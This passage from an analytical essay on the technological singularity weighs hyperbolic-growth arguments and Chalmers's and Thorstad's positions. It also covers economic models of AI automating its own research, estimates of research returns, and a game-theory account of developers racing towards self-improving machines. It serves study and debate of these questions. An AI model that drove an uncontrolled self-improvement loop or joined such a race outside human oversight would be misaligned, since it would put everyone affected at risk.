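
Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid". He said a straight line on such a chart can be extended only if the time axis is linear. He is right, because each equal step to the right on a logarithmic axis divides the remaining time by the same factor, and no number of steps reaches the present. But for the same reason, nobody can extend the chart into the future to show that a singularity is coming.

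Kelly treated the line as exponential growth, but Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits those events best, and Kelly's argument doesn't work against a hyperbola. The table compares an exponential curve and a hyperbola that both start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5. It shows the time to the next doubling that forecasters would measure in different years. On this hyperbola, the time left before the singular date is always twice the time to the next doubling.

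| Year of forecast | Next doubling on the exponential | Next doubling on the hyperbola | Singular date the hyperbola gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | Year 10 |
| 5 | 5 years | 2.5 years | Year 10 |
| 7.5 | 5 years | 1.25 years | Year 10 |
| 9 | 5 years | 0.5 years | Year 10 |

Forecasters observing exponential growth at different times all see the same pattern of growth relative to their own present, so none of them has a reason to think that a singularity is nearer than it was for the others. If growth is hyperbolic, the pattern changes depending on when they observe it, but they all agree on the date of the singularity.

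This makes it possible to check Kelly's claim that the chart would have looked the same in the past. Korotayev's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2029. On that curve, great events were coming about 111 years apart in 1800, 229 years before the singular date. A chart drawn with 1800 as the present would have shown no singularity in that year, because the line would have levelled off at about a century instead of heading towards zero.

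Kelly's claim is true only if the acceleration is an effect of fading memory. Historians could check whether the gaps between events level off in lists of great events made around 1800. If the gaps don't level off, the chart reflects fading memory. Even if they do, the hyperbola still needs some mechanism to keep it going, as the failure of the population curve showed.

### What is supposed to grow

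The computer scientist Ed Felten objects to the name "singularity". In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, disputed the last part in a comment on Felten's post. He pointed out that population growth once rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and 1 percent. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether there is still room for growth to reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity. At 10 percent a quantity doubles in about seven years, and at 100 percent it doubles every year. Felten is right that the event people expect isn't a mathematical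 singularity, but Christiano's definition doesn't require one.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, unlike population. An IQ score, for example, compares a person with other people, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The logarithmic scale that Walsh suggested would turn exponential growth into a straight line, but hyperbolic growth would still go to infinity on the same date.

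A different scale can remove the singularity. Suppose a machine's ability *x* follows the curve 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* is 1, and examiners give it a score of 1 − 1/*x*. An ability of 2 scores 50 percent, an ability of 10 scores 90 percent and an ability of 1,000 scores 99.9 percent. The score equals *t*, so it rises steadily to 100 percent while *x* explodes. Neither scale is wrong, so "intelligence will explode" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a scale and justifies the choice.

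Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. A century ago, people regarded mental arithmetic as a main sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for every one that a human brain does, and this rarely bothers anybody. Szabo thinks that computers have taken over human abilities piece by piece, from arithmetic to accounting to typesetting, and that each piece has had its own period of rapid growth. He called the singularity incoherent and expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the market.

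His forecast about the market looks doubtful now that companies sell single language models that write programs, translate and answer questions on many subjects. But his point about measurement still holds, because a single system's abilities can improve at different rates. A model might improve quickly at algebra and slowly at running a laboratory, and an average of the two would depend on how they were weighted.

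The trilemma includes a related argument. Suppose researchers measure how far machines are from human intelligence by adding up the shortfall on every ability they have identified. Nobody has a complete list of the abilities that make up general intelligence, so the true distance is unknown. Each new ability may also need its own research programme. Adding abilities to the list can increase the total shortfall even while machines improve at everything already on it.

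This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say when machines will match people in general. It is less serious for Good's argument, which depends on the ability to design machines. That ability also combines many skills, including programming, choosing experiments and making chips, but people can test it by its results, as they test an engineering firm, without first deciding how much intelligence it took.

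Szabo also objected to defining a singularity as a point past which nobody can predict. By that definition, he said, the stock market and the weather are both never-ending singularities. The comparison is a little unfair, since people can predict a good deal about both. They can't tell whether it will rain in London a year from today, for example, but they know the temperature won't be 200 degrees. For the definition to be useful, the range of possible outcomes would have to be unpredictable as well as the details, and its advocates should say which predictions they expect to fail.

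### Attempts at a better definition

Amnon Eden, who edited a collection of academic essays on the singularity, thinks that careful accounts of it have more in common than critics allow. Eden (2016) claims in *The Singularity Controversy* that they all involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Neither a faster economy without superhuman minds nor a superhuman mind that changed nothing else would meet all three criteria.

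The weak part of Eden's formula is discontinuity. He describes it as both a turning point in history and a horizon that nobody can see past, and he allows it to last from a few hours to several decades. Kurzweil's singularity is discontinuous only in the sense of a horizon, because he insists that the growth itself is smooth. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier leaps in complexity. He therefore rejects discontinuity if it means a break unlike any before, but not necessarily if it means a loss of foresight. Eden's formula keeps most of the original idea, including this ambiguity.

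Eden also finds the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. Some writers use it for machines that surpass us, which they often regard as a threat to human existence. Others use it for people who have enhanced their minds with technology, and they usually expect this enhancement to end disease and ageing. Two people could therefore agree that a singularity with all three of Eden's marks was coming in 2045 and have opposite events in mind.

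The economist Robin Hanson uses a wider definition, which covers any overwhelming departure from earlier trends followed by very rapid change, and so includes the beginnings of farming and industry. The trilemma compares this with Humpty Dumpty, who told Alice that words meant whatever he chose. But Humpty Dumpty's fault was that he explained his meaning only afterwards. Hanson states his in advance, and historians can compare his cases. Under his definition, though, a singularity would no longer be unique, and for many people uniqueness was the point of the word.

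Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, offers two definitions. In a weak singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a strong singularity, it approaches infinity by a finite date. Kendiukhov knows that this can't literally happen, but he likes the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so people needn't agree on which one counts.

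In his model, the growth rate of machine intelligence *A* is proportional to the intelligence of whoever is doing the engineering. While people do it, their intelligence *I* is fixed and growth is exponential:

d*A*/d*t* = *kIA*

Once *A* reaches *I*, the machines take over, and *A* replaces *I* in the equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

This is hyperbolic growth. Kendiukhov used processor performance as a stand-in for intelligence, with a doubling time of 18 months, and assumed that people were 100 times ahead of machines in 2019. On these assumptions, machines catch up in about ten years and their intelligence becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. He treated the resulting date, around 2030, as a lower bound. Each tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by about five years. His estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, enough to move the date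 by 57 years.

Under the strong definition, processor performance becomes infinite and so passes every threshold for processor performance, but this wouldn't guarantee minds of a better kind, as Vinge's example of a very fast dog shows. And since nothing becomes infinite, the definition describes an event that won't occur. It is useful only as a sign of a change nearby, like the Prandtl–Glauert infinity. In the model, that change comes about two years before the infinity, when machines replace people as the engineers.

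The weak definition picks out roughly that moment, but it drops the idea of a runaway. Kendiukhov points out that machines could overtake people while improving at a steady rate. The definition also doesn't specify which people the machines have to overtake. Walsh asks whether the mark is average intelligence or that of the cleverest person who ever lived, and sees no reason why either would be a natural tipping point.

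A measurable threshold avoids some of these problems. Christiano's is the easiest to check, because economists already estimate the growth of world output and could tell whether it had reached 100 percent a year without a theory of intelligence. But this definition doesn't refer to minds or to what people can foresee, and something other than intelligent machines might cause a singularity of that kind.

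Kelly's essay could supply a threshold closer to Good's idea. The Technium distinguishes minds that can imagine another intelligence but not build one, minds that can copy themselves but not improve on the copy, and minds that can build a smarter mind that can in turn build a smarter one. Kelly thinks people only assume that they belong to the last group. An observer could check whether a machine had designed a better successor, but would have to check each later successor too, so no single observation could establish that the chain will continue.

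The best candidate for a threshold is therefore a point where progress starts to work differently, as the flow of air changes near the speed of sound. The replacement of human engineers by machines is such a point, and people can measure how far it has gone by counting the work that still needs a person. The replacement will probably be gradual, and the growth that follows may be hard to recognise. When Kendiukhov added random fluctuations to his hyperbolic equation, some simulated runs exploded after about 26 periods, others after 85 or 180, and some not at all within 200. Large fluctuations could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

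This threshold does not guarantee an explosion either. In another version of the model, the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, so making the engineer a thousand times more intelligent adds only a fixed amount to the rate. Machines still take over the work and progress still speeds up, but intelligence never becomes infinite.

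## The view that it depends on the strength of the feedback

Kendiukhov's two models differ only in how much a more intelligent engineer speeds up the engineering, yet machine intelligence becomes infinite in only one of them. People who think a singularity depends on conditions therefore want to find out how large that speedup is.

### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers restated Good's argument and made its conditions explicit in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

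1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he did not commit to a date as Kurzweil does. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Because he allowed for defeaters, he claimed only that a singularity will happen if nothing prevents it.

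The clause doesn't cover every failure, though. If good ideas for improving machines ran out, premise 3 would be false, because the machines would lack the ability to go further, not just fail to use it.

Chalmers supported premise 3 with what he called the proportionality thesis. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes it as the claim that greater intelligence will "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design" intelligent machines. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. By the seventy-third generation, intelligence would have risen a thousandfold. That would take about 18 years if a new generation arrived every three months, or nearly 150 years if one arrived every two years.

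Chalmers gave brief evidence for the thesis. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher Thorstad has two objections to this example. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also moved from intelligence to design ability without showing that they go together. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers.

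Chalmers allowed for the second objection by saying that "intelligence" could be replaced with another capacity, such as design ability. But then the example works only if Turing's machines were good at designing machines, and it isn't clear that they could design anything. The first objection seems decisive against the word "always". Chalmers needs only the weaker claim that the thesis holds until machines reach AI++, but one case from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't support that either.

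### Thorstad's reasons for expecting slower growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. He regards the claim that it would as extraordinary, so its supporters must provide strong evidence, and he offers four further reasons to doubt it.

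Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are near the surface and bite easily, while later ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 by spending more as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

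His next reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it would be surprising if all of these could suddenly work a thousand times faster.

Physical limits are a third reason. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly produces heat that engineers struggle to remove.

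Finally, Thorstad thinks intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

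Readers disputed several of these points in the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper. One thought the argument from bottlenecks proves too much, because developers had already built superhuman systems for chess and Go despite any bottlenecks. Another pointed out that developers can often substitute one input for another. If they run short of data, for example, they can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more.

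A third reply was that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and people can turn the proceeds into more AI. A commenter defending the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but listed them as one of five reasons and asked for a strong argument to overcome them. That describes the paper fairly but leaves open how strong the returns would have to be. Answering that requires deciding what to measure and then doing some mathematics.

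### Felten's chess ratings

Ed Felten used chess to argue against Good in another post for Princeton CITP. Elo ratings are set so that a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64 percent of the time. From the 1980s to the late 2010s, the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms improved exponentially.

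Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. The rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time *T* would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. He found this very plausible but didn't claim to know that machine design works this way. He concluded that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

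Ord points out that an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The chess programs that improved linearly in Elo therefore improved exponentially in strength, and neither description is more correct than the other.

This considerably affects Felten's conclusion. If *T* log *T* describes the growth of a rating, the strength it measures grows roughly as *T*^*T*, which eventually overtakes every exponential. So "barely more than linear" may be true only of the scale he chose. Ord's point also applies to Thorstad's figures for Go, though not obviously to his figures for weather forecasts.

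Felten's narrower point still holds. A chess rating on any scale measures how well a program plays, and nobody can infer from it how much faster a better program would design its successor. Finding that out requires measuring research directly.

### The growth condition

Recent models mostly avoid choosing a scale for intelligence. They use *A* for the quality of AI software, usually measured by how much the software can do with a given amount of computing. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion in labour, since the researchers need not become any cleverer.

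Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. With *E* for the amount of research effort and *c* for a constant, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

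The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ. As long as a fixed number of people do the research, this rate falls as *A* rises, as Thorstad would expect.

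Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, so *A* can replace *E* in the equation, with a new constant *k*:

growth rate = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Better software now adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers it. The growth rate rises over time if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if *r* is exactly 1, and keeps falling if *r* is below 1.

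The condition also gives dates. The growth rate, *g*, increases in proportion to its own square, d*g*/d*t* = (λ − β)*g*², which is the equation for hyperbolic growth with the growth rate in place of the quantity. Starting from *g*₀, the solution is:

*g* = *g*₀ / (1 − (λ − β)*g*₀*t*)

The table compares three values of λ − β, all starting with growth of 50 percent a year, compounded continuously. It gives the growth rate and then the level of *A*, which starts at 1.

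| Year | λ − β = +0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%; 1 | 50%; 1 | 50%; 1 |
| 1 | 56%; 1.7 | 50%; 1.6 | 45%; 1.6 |
| 5 | 100%; 32 | 50%; 12 | 33%; 7.6 |
| 9 | 500%; 100,000 | 50%; 90 | 26%; 25 |
| 10 | no value | 50%; 148 | 25%; 32 |
| 20 | no value | 50%; 22,026 | 17%; 243 |

With a difference of +0.2, growth becomes infinite in year 10, while with −0.2 the growth rate has halved by then. If β is 1, these cases correspond to an *r* of 1.2 and an *r* of 0.8, so a fairly small change in returns separates a finite-time singularity from a slowdown. After one year, the level of *A* is almost the same in both cases.

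Even with the slowdown, software in the right-hand column becomes 32 times as efficient in ten years and 243 times as efficient in twenty. People living through this might well find it extraordinary.

The same condition changes what Thorstad's chip example shows. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled around five times for each doubling of research effort, which is an *r* of about 5. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same figure for the amount of computing that a dollar buys.

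Each doubling of chip capacity took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If computers had been doing the research, and doubling their capacity had doubled the amount they could do, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the need for it. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get steadily harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly.

This example has limits. Chip makers spent money on equipment as well as people, and AI researchers would supply only the thinking, so the relevant *r* for chips is lower than 5. Chip components have also shrunk much closer to the size of atoms since 1971. Still, in Thorstad's best-documented case of diminishing returns, the returns were well above the threshold.

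### Estimates for AI software

On a steady path, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on both to estimate *r* for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1.

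Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If nothing intervened, the formula's rate of progress would become infinite less than two months later.

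On these figures, software needs to become only about 370 times more efficient for the pace of progress to rise tenfold, but the result is very sensitive to λ − β. If the difference were 0.1, the same acceleration would take about five years and require a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. Forethought estimates that software can improve about a trillion-fold before it reaches physical limits, though this estimate is very uncertain. A weak feedback loop could therefore use up most of the room for improvement before progress became fast.

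The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Something besides researchers may have been driving the progress that Ho and Whitfill measured. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, *r* would be 0.99, though that isn't a better estimate, because they fitted λ and β together.

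The most likely candidate is computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements also work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

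Other gaps in the data could mean that *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out the improvements developers make after an AI model's initial training, and they treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Even a large crowd of mediocre researchers may never equal one very good one. The economic models are also far outside their tested range, since economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year.

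Full automation could bring a large initial speed-up whatever the value of *r*, though the speed-up would later fade if *r* were below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. An AI system uses around half a million tokens on work that takes a researcher a day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's.

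### Experiments, data and tasks that resist automation

Twenty million researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other work. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove this obstacle, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

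Small experiments may be enough, though. Researchers already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing in AI research, which may be the most important unknown in the argument about software, but their results were inconclusive.

The data constraint varies more from field to field. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, however, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research often allows this too, but an advance in biology may have to wait for a slow physical experiment.

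Progress might therefore explode in one area only. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, separates a narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI useful elsewhere. Only the narrow ability has to feed back into research for this to happen. AI systems might become superhuman at making AI more efficient while the economy hardly changed. This would fit Good's description of machines designing better machines, but not his conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind.

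Cunningham and his co-authors also show how a loop can pass the threshold and then stall. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Other steps have little room for improvement. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. They expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to check, after which further gains depend on progress on the rest.

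This is a more exact form of Thorstad's bottleneck argument, and it can be answered in a similar way. A bottleneck limits the total gain only while the hard task stays hard. If AI takes over more tasks quickly enough, the slow part keeps shrinking and growth can continue to accelerate. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard, so this answer shows only that an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks.

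### Feedback through hardware and the economy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. If AI also helps people design chips and build factories, progress may accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. Forethought compares three loops, using figures it describes as very rough.

| What AI improves | Main delay in the loop | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
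|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000 times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent with the first two loops combined and about 90 percent with all three. These estimates are judgments informed by past returns and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Acceleration is most likely in the production loop because doubling the number of robots that can build everything needed for more robots would double output, unless raw materials ran short.

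The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is thus the slowest, and the fastest is the least certain to accelerate. Forethought describes scenarios in which progress would not follow one smooth curve. In one, a gradual explosion, progress is at first no faster than it was from 2020 to 2024 because factories take years to build. In another, software improves a thousandfold in a burst and then slows until the hardware loops catch up.

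The most general treatment is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They model a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

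Two feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8 percent and hardware progress by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6 percent and software progress by 0.3 percent. Neither sector could sustain its own acceleration, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. Their combined strength is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers, which is about 1.02, just above the threshold of 1.

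Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years, assuming full automation of software research and automation of only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Because full automation of software research is assumed, the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will arrive. The model also stops being useful at the point where it reaches infinity.

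Evidence for the economic loop is thin so far. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year and pays for some chips. But investors provide most of the money, so for now the loop depends largely on what they expect AI to earn.

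These studies are also only partly independent. Davidson is one of Chan's 21 co-authors, Halperin and Whitfill worked with Cunningham, and several of the papers rely on the same few estimates of efficiency. If those estimates are too high because computing power was growing at the same time, most of the conclusions are too high as well.

### How short a cycle can get

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers train a model, use it and then train another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and finds that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

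In the hyperbolic equation, growth is proportional to the square of ability. If ability starts at 1, the constant can be chosen so that the continuous version reaches infinity after three months. If the same rule is instead applied in steps, with a new generation of machines every three months, each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after two years it has 53 digits. No real quantity could grow this way for long, but the stepped version is finite on every date.

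Only a finite number of three-month steps fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. Ord proves that growth in steps becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and ability increases without bound.

Generations meet the first condition if each takes half as long as the one before. They don't meet it if they shorten only as slowly as Kurzweil's doubling times, so in that case there is no singular date. The size of each improvement matters little, because adding the same small amount in every generation is sufficient if the times shrink fast enough, and no amount is sufficient otherwise.

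A falling doubling time is therefore not sufficient either. The curve from *AI 2027* in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last fits infinitely many doublings into 40 months, but only about thirteen three-month generations fit into that period. The curve could reach infinity only if developers also shortened the generations without limit.

Ord describes a class of growth between exponential growth and growth with a singularity, which earlier models mostly overlooked. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises for ever, but slowly enough that *A* is finite on every date. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so this is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil described. Models that use a simple power of *A* cannot produce such cases, because any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. Ord expects growth in this class whenever progress accelerates but improvement comes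 in steps that cannot become arbitrarily short. An example is growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on indefinitely.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times close to zero. Some loops are short, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changes. Large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model between runs or make training more efficient, though nobody knows how much this would shorten the whole cycle.

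He thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. Progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as automation shortens each generation, and settles into a much faster exponential once the generations can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off near some limit. Even without the acceleration, a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, so the lack of a mathematical singularity is not very reassuring.

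His result also extends Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers relied on a single moment in history. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future of the process, so neither believers nor sceptics can settle the question with measurements over a limited range, such as current returns, unless they assume the form of the equation. A measured *r* is still some evidence, for an explosion if it is above 1 and against one if it is below.

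### What AI contributes to AI research now

Current measurements can still show whether the loop is near the threshold. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. In the company's R&D Automation Index, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

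AI can do a large share of the work without an equally large gain in speed. If AI did the 26 percent instantly and people did the other 74 percent one task after another at their old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90 percent to make it ten times as fast. People can also use the time AI frees to help with the remaining tasks, which would speed up the work, or to check what AI has done, which would not.

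Direct reports of productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

AI systems also perform unevenly on research tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, and one automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate projects lasting months.

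*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such evidence to test whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and his co-authors measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also estimate that the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, the loop can sustain its acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain doubles the amount of effective research, which means an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

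They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research by only about half. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the gain has been rising lately and don't rule one out in the near future. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

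The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying estimates. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and AI would already have passed it. The comparison is loose, because Cunningham and his co-authors count computing as a research input and Ho and Whitfill counted only people. The threshold could also be above 15 percent, because the return to research is lower if research inputs are growing faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

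AI companies could narrow this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no data on the share spent on running AI systems. Ord would also like companies to publish the generation time, and he suggests governments might require the leading ones to report it.

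## Whether people could prevent or delay it

If a singularity depends on the strength of a feedback loop and the length of each cycle, people might avoid one by weakening or slowing the loop. Vinge thought competition would stop them, because anyone who holds back gives rivals an advantage. Whether he was right depends partly on what rivals stand to gain and lose.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or to race towards machines that design their own successors. The developers could be companies or countries. Each cell of the table shows the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B. The numbers are only illustrative.

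| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Vinge's argument well.

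The table leaves out any danger from the machines themselves. Suppose that mutual restraint is safe, but that if one or both developers race, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then worth half as much on average.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B does, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back if it can trust the other to do so.

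How much trust A needs depends on the danger. If *q* is the chance of disaster and *p* is the probability that B holds back, A does better on average by holding back when:

*p* > (1 − *q*)/(3*q*)

If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, A has reason to hold back only if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. If the chance is 30 percent, A needs to be 78 percent sure. At 25 percent or below, A has no reason to hold back, even if it is certain that B will, and below 25 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

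Each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger, whether or not that estimate is accurate. If developer B thinks disaster is only 10 percent likely, B will race. If developer A thinks it is 90 percent likely but knows B's opinion, A will race too, even though A would gladly have held back if B did the same. Vinge said that governments would go ahead even in deadly fear of the result. That follows if each government expects the others to race, but not if they all fear the result and know that the others do too.

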